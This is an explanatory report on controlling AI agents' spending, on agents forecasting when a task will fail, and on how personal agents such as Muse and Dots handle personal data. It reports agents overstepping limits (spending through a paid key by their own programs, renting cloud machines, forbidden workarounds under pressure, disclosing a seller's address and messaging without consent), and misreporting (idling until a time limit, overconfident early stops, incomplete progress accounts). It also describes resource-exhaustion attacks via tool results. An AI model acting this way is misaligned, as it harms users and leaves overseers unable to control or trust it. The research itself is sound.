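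- Checking the real bill after every third call reduced the average excess in the second case to 23%.

Khan found four complaints about missing or wrong usage figures in one framework, so the problem occurs, though probably not often on this scale. Frequently checking usage figures against the bill would require billing data that arrives within seconds, but AWS billing data can take up to a day.

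### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Splitting a budget among sub-agents in advance removes the race, because no two draw on the same balance. Ye and Tan developed this idea into an "agent contract", which states the task, the tools the agent may use, the conditions for success, and limits on time and each kind of resource. One example allows 100,000 tokens, ten web searches, 300 seconds of computing and $5 in outside costs. The agent has to stop when it reaches any of these limits.

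An agent can issue contracts to its own sub-agents, but their combined budgets must not exceed its own. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% of the budget for coordination and surprises, then dividing the rest equally or by the expected difficulty of each part. With a budget of $5.00, a reserve of $0.50 and three sub-agents with difficulty weights of 2, 2 and 1, the shares would be $1.80, $1.80 and $0.90. If the first sub-agent finishes after spending $1.10, its unused $0.70 goes into the reserve for the others to use.

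The rule also limits sub-agents that start sub-agents of their own. Under a $5.00 budget, the 155 sub-agents in the earlier example would average about three cents each, and the branching would end when a sub-agent's share was too small to pay for a single call.

Ye and Tan tested contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. They ran each problem once with a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. With the contract, average token use fell by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop in success was not statistically significant, but a real loss of that size would be easy to miss with only 70 problems.

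The token cap can explain only part of the saving. Runs without a contract already averaged below 50,000 tokens, and usage varied enormously, which suggests that a few very long runs raised the average. Runs under a contract also had half as many rounds and received regular updates on their remaining budget. The experiment therefore supports using these measures together, but can't separate the effect of the hard cap from the effect of telling the agent about it.

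In a second experiment, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule that the agents' budgets must fit within the total. The rule covers only how much each agent is allotted, so it was not broken when one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Ye and Tan explain that providers report total usage only after a call has finished, so software that waits for the report cannot stop a call midway and can only block the next one.

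Quoting the maximum cost in advance closes most of that gap. In Khan's comparison, the contract software also stayed within a two-cent budget when it checked each call's estimated cost beforehand.

### Tying each budget to verified progress

Designers who divide a budget among sub-agents must also decide what happens when one fails. If each retry comes with new money, an attacker can cause failures to drive up spending, but without retries, one broken web page can waste all the work done so far. Chen and colleagues designed their Bounded Autonomy system to avoid both outcomes.

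Before the run starts, trusted software outside the agent, called the host, defines the subtasks and their dependencies. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but cannot add new subtasks. Each subtask gets its budget once, after the host has verified the subtasks it depends on. The agent cannot get more money by restarting the work, changing the plan or renaming the subtask.

The host checks progress against outside records instead of relying on what the agent or its tools report. In the clinic errand, before releasing the budget for telling Sam, it would look up the new appointment in the clinic's booking system rather than accept a "booking complete" message on a web page.

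Chen and colleagues set each budget by measuring how much similar subtasks used in ordinary runs. The budget has to be slightly larger than the expected use because of the reservations. For example, a subtask whose three calls use 10,000, 12,000 and 15,000 tokens consumes 37,000 in total. But if the quote for the third call is 19,000, the subtask needs a budget of at least 41,000, or the host will refuse that call.

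All model and tool calls pass through a gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent. It follows the reserve-and-settle steps described above and adds two safeguards. If the connection fails and it is unclear whether a call went through, the gateway keeps the money reserved and does not automatically resend the call. It also checks results before the agent receives them and can withhold a suspicious one, even though the provider has already charged for it.

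When a subtask runs out of money or gets stuck, the host freezes it and may attempt a recovery. Recovery money comes from a separate pool, set aside at the start as a fixed share of the total. All subtasks share this pool and a maximum number of recovery attempts, and neither can increase during the run. Before attempting a recovery, the host checks what the agent has already done. For example, if a clinic's records show the new booking, the agent must not book and pay again.

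Chen and colleagues tested the system with two models on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but no budgets, gateway or recovery pool. In ordinary conditions, success was 76% with or without the safeguards for Qwen3.8-Flash, and rose from 83% to 86% with them for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Token use changed by less than 2%.

The results under attack were more mixed. These figures are for Qwen at the highest strength of each attack:

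| Attack | Tokens without safeguards | Change with safeguards | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | −76.9% | (3 points higher) | (3 points lower) |
| Useless text that stays in the context | 274,700 | −22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | −5.1% | 43% | 48% |

The system worked best against large tool results, where it prevented most of the extra cost with a small drop in the success rate. It helped much less against false errors, partly because these had added little cost. Against text that stays in the context, it saved money, but many more tasks failed. Dividing tokens by the success rate gives roughly 480,000 tokens per completed task without the safeguards and 495,000 with them. The budget still limited the total bill, but it did not lower the cost of each completed task.

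At every attack strength, the success rate was between 21% and 31% without the recovery pool and between 55% and 64% with it. The agents used less than 40% of the pool's tokens, so the pool did not need to be large.

These results depend on Chen and colleagues' assumptions that nobody has compromised the host or the gateway, that the agent can't bypass them, and that the provider counts tokens correctly and respects the maximum answer length. The host also needs to know the subtasks in advance and have reliable records to check them against. A company that handles refunds can often meet these conditions, but a personal agent looking for good childcare probably can't, because no database records whether it has succeeded.

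The system's budget counts only model tokens. Separate limits cover the number, length and duration of tool calls, but an agent could still rent an expensive computer with one permitted call.

### Where a limit can sit

Developers can place a limit in the agent's own code, at a gateway, with the model provider or on the cloud account. Each position covers different spending:

| Position | What it can limit | Main weakness |
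|---|---|---|
| Agent code | Steps, tokens and money for each sub-agent | Misses anything the agent does through another program |
| Gateway | All calls routed through it, from any agent to any provider | Fails if the agent has another way out |
| Model provider | The length of each answer, and an account's total model spending | Covers one provider and usually can't distinguish between sub-agents |
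| Cloud account | Rented machines and other services as well as models | May react slowly, and can stop unrelated work |

The cases in the previous section show why setting a limit in one place is rarely enough. In the Codex session where the agent wrote its own programs to use a paid key, any count kept in the agent's code would have missed those programs' calls. A gateway would have caught them only if the key had been stored there instead of in the agent's working folder. A limit at the provider could have stopped them, but the one on the developer's account did not work. In the DN42 case, only a limit on the cloud account, or on what the agent could buy there, would have helped.

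AWS's customer guidance *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends enforcing budgets outside the agent's loop so that manipulated instructions cannot make the agent ignore them. Khan suggests using the provider's cap as an overall limit and setting a smaller budget for each agent within it. The provider's cap is harder to bypass, but it can't stop one wasteful sub-agent while letting the others continue.

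A gateway can still let spending exceed the budget if it checks the cost after each call. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, did this in Khan's two-cent test and went over budget every time.

### The cloud companies' new spending caps

Until 2026, cloud customers could set spending alerts but had few ways to enforce a limit. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* describes a cap at the model-provider level, and Google and AWS have since introduced broader caps.

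AWS announced monthly spend limits for projects on 16 September, but is still releasing them to a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources. The customer can restart it by raising the limit. If the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

The limit must be at least $20 or AWS's estimate of the month's likely spending, whichever is greater. That estimate includes machines already running, so someone who discovers that an agent has rented five large servers would have to stop some of them before setting a low limit.

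Customers can also choose gentler measures that start earlier. About seven days before AWS expects the project to reach its limit, it can block new resources. At five days it can pause idle resources, and at four days it can pause the most expensive ones. For some customised AI models, this last measure deletes the model, and the customer has to train it again. Because these measures rely on a forecast several days ahead, they suit a slow overrun better than an agent that spends thousands of dollars in an afternoon.

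Google Cloud released spend caps as a public preview in July. Each cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, the company's agent platform, and two services that run customers' code. The list excludes ordinary rented machines, so this cap would not have stopped purchases like those of the DN42 agent.

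When spending reaches the cap, Google blocks new requests but finishes those already running. Storage and other fixed resources still cost money. Google estimates costs from list prices so it can react before the final bill is ready. It warns that enforcement is still not instant and that customers must pay for any excess, and it advises them to set the cap slightly below their real limit. If a customer lifts the cap during a month, it will not apply again that month unless the customer raises the amount.

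In early December, AWS added spending limits to Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent*. AWS also previewed Greenlight, a service that keeps agents within a company's written rules. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, links the Bedrock controls to another way of saving money, sending easier tasks to cheaper models. AWS has a commercial reason to offer both. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said that unpredictable bills were holding back the adoption of agents, according to Goldstuck (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*.

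### Whether hard caps should be the default

These cloud caps protect only customers who set them. Willison (2026), a software developer, argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services charging by use should have a hard cap from the start, which customers could remove by ticking a box that clearly states the risk of an unlimited bill. Willison points out that agents make it much easier for people to start services that cost money. An email alert sent at midnight does not stop the spending while the customer is asleep.

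The main objection is that a cap can shut down a service that is working properly. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023), written before agents were common, notes that a business may get an unexpected surge in visitors. An online shop could reach its cap and go offline on its best day of the year. The article adds that businesses might use less than they need to stay below the limit. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

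That seems likely for individuals and small projects. It is less clear for a company that earns far more than $10,000 during a busy day, and Willison gives no figures on what customers prefer. AWS intends its project limits mainly for experiments and learning, and recommends them for live services only if a brief pause is acceptable. The hosting company Vercel has gone further by pausing production deployments by default, a change it says it made in response to customer feedback (*Spend Management now pauses production deployments by default*). This is still weaker than what Willison proposes, because it takes effect only once a customer has set an amount.

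A hard cap can also help an attacker. Chen and colleagues list interrupting tasks as one possible aim of an attack on an agent's resources. Someone who wants to take a service offline could try to use up its budget, and a low cap would make that easier.

AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends gradual throttling and requests for approval over an outright shutdown. With throttling, the system accepts fewer calls per minute as spending approaches the daily budget. AWS advises slowing the system down when many users are making normal requests, but stopping a single session that is stuck in a loop. It also suggests separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day, so that a small limit can stop a stuck session before it affects other users.

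This answers much of the objection to hard caps, because stopping one task does not take the shop offline. But throttling alone doesn't limit total spending. A runaway agent slowed to half speed takes twice as long to spend the same amount, which helps only if somebody notices in time. A company could therefore give each task a strict cap, throttle the service as a whole, and set a much higher hard cap on the account in case both fail. None of these companies has published figures on how often its caps prevent a loss or interrupt useful work, so customers have to choose the amounts largely by judgement.

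## Whether an agent can tell when to stop

A spending cap stops an agent only after it has spent the money. If an agent is asked to book a clinic appointment for next week and no slots are free, no budget will make the task succeed, and a good assistant would say so after checking a page or two. To do the same, the agent has to judge partway through whether the task can still succeed and how much the rest will cost.

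Costs are hard to predict because they vary so much from run to run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 500 software bugs to fix, four times each. The most expensive run on a bug typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. When the models forecast their token use before starting, the forecasts were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39 (1 would be perfect). Models generally used more tokens on the 100 bugs that all of them failed to fix than on the 230 that all of them fixed.

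### How BAGEN tests an agent's forecasts

An agent may forecast better once it has seen how the work is going. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* (short for "budget-aware agent") by asking for a new forecast after every turn. They distinguish an internal budget, the computing the model itself uses, from an external budget, the resources its actions use up, such as money, time or storage space. In the clinic errand, the tokens count toward the internal budget and the $25 fee toward the external one.

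The test uses four kinds of task:

| Task | What the agent does | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | Tokens, within a budget of 2,500 |
| Search-R1 | Answers questions that take several searches | Tokens, within a budget of 3,500 |
| SWE-bench | Fixes reported bugs in real software | Tokens, over at most 160 turns |
| Warehouse | Runs a simulated electronics supplier for about five months | Money, weeks and storage space |

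Lin and colleagues first let each model do the task without a budget and recorded every turn. They then replayed the recording to the same model, one turn at a time. After each turn, the model saw the history and the resources used so far, and had to either estimate a range for the resources still needed or answer "impossible". Because the run was already finished, the researchers knew the correct answer and could keep the resources used for forecasting separate from those used for the task.

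When a run succeeded, a good forecast had to contain the true figure and also be narrow. If *R* is what the run actually went on to use, and the forecast runs from *L* to *H*, the score is

1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*

if *R* lies within the range, and 0 if it doesn't. The score cannot fall below 0. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 more tokens:

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| 900 to 1,100 | 0.8 |
| 600 to 1,500 | 0.1 |
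| 500 to 900 | 0, because the range is too low |
| "Impossible" | 0, because the run succeeded |

When a run failed, the correct answer was "impossible", and Lin and colleagues measured separately how well the models recognised this.

### Optimistic forecasts and late alarms

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. Being good at a task did not make a model much better at forecasting. Opus answered the most search questions correctly (75.8%), but its predicted ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet.

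In runs that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, acting on the alarms saved tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended at the model's first "impossible":

| Model | Failing runs stopped | Tokens saved on failing runs | False alarms per forecast on successful runs |
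|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

The policy lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were large even though most alarms came late, probably in part because the policy acts on the first "impossible", even if the model would have reversed that judgment a turn later. A minority of early alarms can therefore save a lot. The savings also came mostly from the warehouse and software tasks, and were close to zero on the short search tasks.

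The policy missed about half of the failing runs altogether. The savings also don't include the compute needed to forecast after every turn, which could be considerable when the history is long.

Training improved models' judgment of whether a task was still feasible more than their estimates of the amount needed. On Sokoban puzzles, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy at judging feasibility, while the share of its estimated ranges that contained the true amount rose from 10.5% to only 47%. After training, that share was higher on other tasks, at 57% for the search task and 79% for the warehouse's costs. But models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score, which is a problem for a personal agent that books a clinic appointment one day and looks for childcare the next.

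### Why early signs of failure mislead

An agent's low confidence partway through a task reveals little about the final result, because the agent may be about to try something better. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. They measured how well this and other signals separated failing runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored 0.85 at the end of a run, but no signal they tested averaged above 0.60 at the halfway point. On one set of hard web searches, the agent changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 changes.

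Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to try again. In their experiments, this worked better than stepping in midway, but it can't save money on the first attempt.

### Newer models and the opposite mistake

Newer models sometimes overestimate how long a task will take them. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to forecast their own completion times for 222 tasks. Sol's forecasts were too high 83% of the time, Astra's 66% and Fable's 63%. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Because this test measured time instead of tokens, it doesn't show whether newer models have become less prone to underestimating their token use.

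Astra was much better at keeping to a time limit than at predicting one. When told to work for a set time, it finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs, compared with 4% for Fable. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined, the agent appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up. Although the longest set time was typically 16 times the shortest, scores improved with more time on only about a quarter of the tasks.

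Agents can also stop too soon because they wrongly believe they have succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long coding projects, six of the models typically used only 24–37% of the time budget on steps they failed. The agents usually stopped once their own tests passed, but if they had misunderstood the instructions, their tests contained the same mistake.

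Users seem to notice when an agent runs too long more than when it stops too early. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of agent failures and found that 15.4% described an agent that kept running without progress and 4.5% described one that stopped early. But users may not recognise an early stop if the agent says it has finished.

To decide whether more work is worth the money, an agent has to consider its budget throughout the task. *AllocBench* (2026) found that four leading models could do this in an abstract game, where they usually held back a scarce resource until they had evidence that it would be useful again. When the same choice involved realistic tools, they focused on the immediate problem and mentioned the budget only when it had almost run out.

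### Letting another program decide

A separate program can make the forecast instead. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on records of earlier runs to predict a range for token use. The ranges were meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time. They did so 82–93% of the time, compared with 53–77% for the agents' own ranges. In a replay of 288 coding runs, stopping rules based on these forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and just as many runs reached their recorded end, although reaching the end does not mean the agent had fixed the bug. The forecasts were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task until the model had about 20 examples to learn from.

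Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small models to predict failure from an agent's three most recent steps. A monitor like this has to pay for itself. If it avoids *A* dollars of work, costs *M* dollars to run and wrongly stops *F* runs that would have succeeded, it lowers the cost per success only when

*A* > *M* + *F* × *c*,

where *c* is the average cost of a success without the monitor. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 70 succeed, so a success costs $1.43. A monitor that costs $2 in total and stops two good runs has to avoid more than $4.86 of work. The formula values a lost success only at its cost, and a user may value it much more highly.

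On one set of bugs, the StopLoss monitor cost 44 cents for 425 runs and kept 99% of the successes, but it caught only 5% of the failures and lowered the cost per success by 4.5%. On a harder set, it lowered the cost by 24% with one agent, which lost 28% of its successes, and by 31% with another, which lost 8%. Claude Opus 5 was better at recognising failing runs, but monitoring with it cost $127, and the cost per success rose by 35%.

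### Giving the agent a way to give up

Agents sometimes carry on after they have enough evidence to know they should stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models bugs to fix and put obstacles in the way, such as files the agent had no permission to change. When only outside help could solve the problem, the agents had enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made about 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used the entire 80-step budget.

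Chen, Zhao and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7%, and the average number of extra calls to 17.5. The agents could already end a run by reporting that they hadn't verified their work, so the explicit offer of help seems to have made a difference. The two GPT-5.6 models never used up the budget even without the tool, while the smallest Qwen model asked for help in only a fifth of the blocked runs.

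The tool also led to some unnecessary requests. In ten runs, agents gave up on a fault that would have cleared after another try. Nine of these runs involved GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

The agents in this experiment were blocked, but a shortage of money or time can create similar pressure. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) points out that an agent without enough time or budget may have to choose between failing and skipping safety checks. The clinic agent, for instance, might book a slot without checking the user's calendar. In the University of Maryland's *Study: Future AI Needs Stronger Safeguards*, the computer scientist Shayan Shabihi argues that developers must train agents to accept failure. Shabihi co-led a simulation in which agents under deadline or resource pressure broke safety rules despite knowing their actions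 were dangerous.

Giving agents a way to hand over the task may relieve some of this pressure. In the experiment with blocked agents, a tool for doing so reduced the share of runs in which agents attempted forbidden workarounds from 3.89% to 0.68%. Even without a special tool, some agents are more open about the limits of their abilities when a task is hard. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), agents acknowledged these limits in 2 of 120 assessments when a task was easy and in 62 of 120 when it was hard.

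### Using a forecast without relying on it

Developers can tell an agent its budget so that it can plan. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows Claude a running count of its remaining tokens, so that it can summarise its findings before the tokens run out. Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and recommends a separate enforced limit on each response. It also warns that Claude may refuse a task or stop early if the budget is clearly too small.

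The token count includes each piece of text only once, so it doesn't measure the bill. In Anthropic's three-turn example, the agent uses 19,000 tokens of its budget, but the model processes about 36,000, including the resent history.

An agent's forecast can still be a useful reason to pause. If the agent answers "impossible", the software can save the work and ask the user what to do, so a false alarm briefly delays the task instead of ending it. A missing alarm is much weaker evidence that the task is on track, since agents gave no alarm in about half of the failing runs in BAGEN. A misleading web page could also influence the forecast. The outside cap therefore has to stay in place whatever the agent predicts.

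An agent that needs another $4 but keeps forecasting $1 will ask for more money four times, and each request will look like the last. With each request, the software could show the total spent so far, taken from its own records. It could also limit the number of extensions.

The user also needs to know what the agent has already done. In the experiment with blocked agents, the agents explained the obstacle and what they needed in nearly every request for help, but gave an incomplete account of their own progress in 35.7% of requests. If the clinic agent stops after paying the $25 fee and reports only that "the booking page isn't working", it omits the payment, which the user most needs to know about before trying again.

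## How a personal agent gathers and discloses personal data

The user will probably see the $25 fee on her card statement even if the agent forgets to mention it. She is much less likely to find out where her personal data went. Copies of the old test result from her email, for example, could end up in several places:

| Point | What can happen to the test result | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Account permission | The user lets the agent read her email | Nobody new yet, but the agent can now open every message |
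| Reading | The email search returns the result | The agent, on its cloud computer |
| Context | The software sends the text to the model at each later step | The model, and any safety software that checks the calls |
| Provider's servers | The provider processes the text to run the model | The provider, and possibly its staff or contractors |
| Outside tools | The agent copies it into a form or message | The company that runs the tool, and the recipient |
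| Memory | The agent saves a note about it | The agent in later tasks, the user and possibly the provider |
| Logs | The record of the run keeps a copy | The user and possibly the provider |
| Training | The provider uses the conversation to improve its models | The provider, and other people if a model later repeats it |

### What a permission opens up

Meta lets Muse users choose which apps to connect and how much access to give, so the agent can have permission to read email but not to send it. Dots users also choose which apps to connect and what a Dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). These choices usually apply to a whole account or a kind of action, so an agent with permission to read email can read a test result as well as a confirmation from a clinic.

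Lahjouji and Colaco point out that agents often hold broader permissions than any one task needs. Files are a particular problem because they usually have no access rules of their own, and an agent can read all of any file it can open. When Muse launched, SiliconANGLE noted that Meta was asking for far more information than Facebook or Instagram can access. Muse also collects public information about users and their contacts.

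Users and providers can disagree about what a user has allowed. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including his messages, without his permission. Meta replied that this requires two opt-ins, one in Apple's settings and one in Muse, but Aten said he had not granted them. Grantham-Philips, who describes the dispute, adds that Apple has since promised new Mac controls on agents' access to mail, messages and browsing history.

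### On the provider's servers

Muse holds each user's data in a virtual machine that other users' agents cannot reach. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Muse still sends "limited data" out of that machine for inference (running the model) and telemetry (reports on how the software is working). This data can include the test result, because a model can't work on text it doesn't receive. Separate safety models also inspect the main model's inputs and outputs.

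Meta has promised an encrypted version, Muse Confidential VM, for which only the user will hold the key. It was not yet available when TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) appeared in early October. Meta says that "not even Meta can access" the data in the encrypted version, which implies that it could technically access data in the standard one.

A Dot's separate cloud computer keeps other users out, but does not by itself keep the data from OpenAI. People working for a provider may also read the data. OpenAI has paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*, though the report is not about Dots.

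An encrypted messaging app offers less protection than users might expect once they connect an agent to it. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* explains that end-to-end encryption protects a message as it travels between two people, but an agent needs the message in plain text to act on it. If Sam sends a message and the user's agent reads it, the encryption no longer protects the agent's copy.

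### What outside services receive

Each tool call gives some information to whoever runs the tool. If the agent looked up directions to a clinic for Sam, the map service would receive the clinic's address and might infer why someone was going there. New America warns that an agent could infer a health condition from a calendar entry and pass it to an unrelated service. That service would keep the information under its own policy, so changing the settings in Muse or ChatGPT later would not delete its copy.

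Muse protects passwords and payment details more strictly than other data. The agent can use a password without seeing it, and the payment service Link generates a single-use card number, so a shop never gets the real one. Meta also runs a separate agent that must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and OpenAI describes a separate check before a Dot acts. Hiding a card number is much easier than checking whether a sentence in an email reveals too much.

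### Memory and the people in it

Muse keeps much fuller notes than the agent in the clinic errand, which saved one line about Sam. TIME examined Muse's internal instructions and found that every hour it updates files on the user and on people who come up in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The files can cover how people met, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" within a social group. Muse also analyses the day's conversations every night and tries to infer goals the user has not mentioned.

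Sam could therefore have a file without ever having used Muse. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson said that, to be helpful, Muse remembers what matters to users, including information they choose to share about other people. Sam had no say in what Muse remembered, although an assistant that forgot who Sam was would certainly be less useful.

Users can read these notes through Muse's file browser, though TIME questions whether most of them know this. They can also tell Muse to "forget" something, but that does not necessarily erase the message in which they mentioned it, and Muse has internal instructions not to point this out. Dots users can turn off memory sharing between Dots and ChatGPT. Doing so does not automatically delete what the agent has already received, Grantham-Philips reports. OpenAI accepts requests to see, correct or delete personal information, but users'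 rights depend on where they live.

An agent's memory also carries facts from one setting into another. In an example from New America, a user asks an agent to find a physical therapist. Later, when the user applies for disability accommodations, the agent uses that request to recommend insurance coverage. The user may be grateful, but never decided to let the agent use the earlier request this way.

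### Logs and training

Meta gives users a full audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. Such a log could help the woman in the example find out whether her agent sent her test result to anyone. The log may also contain a copy of the result, so a user who wants to delete the information has to check there too.

Fried (2026) points out in *Meta's new motto* that Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models by default, though users can turn this off. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations or the data on a user's virtual machine with its advertising systems. Fried adds that some of Muse's protections do not apply to Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app. Meta could therefore treat a question about the clinic differently depending on which of its apps the user types it into.

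Muse agents also send Meta "shared lessons", for example about when a reminder is most persuasive. Their instructions are to remove names and other identifying details first. Meta says it uses the lessons to improve the product. The agent has to recognise which details could identify someone, and an unusual illness or job may be enough even without a name. It is unclear whether turning off training also stops the agent from sending these lessons.

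ChatGPT users can choose under "Data controls" whether their conversations help improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not use temporary chats to create memories or improve its models, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI wrote these rules for conversations in ChatGPT, but a Dot also works in connected apps, so its user has more places to check than a chat history.

### The seller's address

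In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a deal with a buyer he did not know and gave the buyer his home address for the pickup. Within a day, the buyer turned up outside the house late at night, and Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, again without his knowledge. Grantham-Philips reported the case for the Associated Press in October.

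Robb later traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address. With another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error. Robb and the keyboard buyer made amends, and Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

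Nobody hacked Robb's account, and Muse had permission to use the profile. A home address isn't much of a secret in this setting either, since a buyer collecting a keyboard has to know where to go. A rule that kept every address confidential would have made the sale impossible, but the same disclosure would have happened under a rule that let Muse share anything in the profile. A theory of privacy has to consider the circumstances of the disclosure to explain what went wrong.

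### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is the theory that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from. The theory describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the information type and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the sender shares the information, such as confidentiality, receiving something in return, or the subject's agreement.

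Suppose that the agent includes the reason for the user's visit in its booking request to the clinic and also in its message to Sam:

| Parameter | Booking request | Message to Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, on the user's behalf | The agent, on the user's behalf |
| Recipient | The clinic | Sam |
| Data subject | The user | The user |
| Information type | The reason for her visit | The reason for her visit |
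| Transmission principle | A patient confides in a clinic so that it can treat her | A friend learns what is needed to drive her, and she decides what else to say |
| Appropriate? | Yes | No |

The fact is the same in both columns, and only the recipient and the transmission principle differ. Other changes can also affect whether a disclosure is appropriate. If the agent sends Sam the date instead of the reason, the information type changes and the message becomes appropriate. Sending the reason might also be appropriate if the user had already told Sam about her condition and asked for advice. If the agent told the clinic something from Sam's messages, the data subject would be Sam, who never agreed to that.

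In Robb's case, most of the parameters were appropriate. The agent acted for the seller, the recipient was a buyer, and the information was a pickup address. The disclosure violated the transmission principle, because sellers normally give out an address after they have accepted an offer and know when somebody is coming. Muse accepted the offer without telling Robb. A prompt to confirm the deal would probably have made the same disclosure acceptable.

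The theory is less helpful when people disagree about the norms. Some users would tell Sam everything, while others would take a taxi to avoid explaining. An agent has to infer a user's preference from old messages or ask the user.

### Leaks in tasks that succeed

Several research teams have measured how often agents respect these norms. In a pilot study for *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), the personal agent OpenClaw worked through 39 series of tasks. It failed to protect privacy in 87 of 240 tasks, and it completed 67 of those 87 successfully. In one case, it scheduled a meeting to dismiss an employee and told that employee about a covert investigation. In another, it sent out a family reunion itinerary that disclosed relatives' health needs, a separation and a planned marriage proposal.

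Staab and colleagues, who work at Google Research and ETH Zurich, then built a much larger test called PrivacyBench. (An unrelated benchmark from 2025 has the same name.) It consists of 986 sequences, each with four to eight tasks, for a total of 5,873. In each sequence, an agent works for one user with email, calendar and notes, and it can also post on social media. New messages and events arrive between tasks. The test runs as follows:

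1. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it. The facts carry no label such as "confidential", so the agent has to infer who should know them.
2. The agent receives a request that it can fulfil without telling anyone a fact they should not know.
3. One AI judge checks everything the agent sends or changes for disclosures to people who are not on the list. Another judges whether the agent did what the user wanted.

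A sequence passes only if none of its tasks contains a leak. The last column below shows the pass rate to expect for six tasks, the average length, if each task carried an independent risk:

| Model | Tasks without a leak | Sequences without a leak | Expected for six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% | 52.9% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% | 51.6% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 38.3% | 33.7% |
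| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 37.8% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.5% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

If leaks are independent and an agent avoids one in a share *p* of its tasks, its expected probability of getting through *n* tasks without a leak is *p*ⁿ. Gemini 3.8 Flash avoids a leak in 89.5% of tasks, so its expected probability for six tasks is 0.895⁶, or about 0.51. The real results are slightly better, perhaps because leaks tend to cluster in the same sequences, and also because the sequences differ in length.

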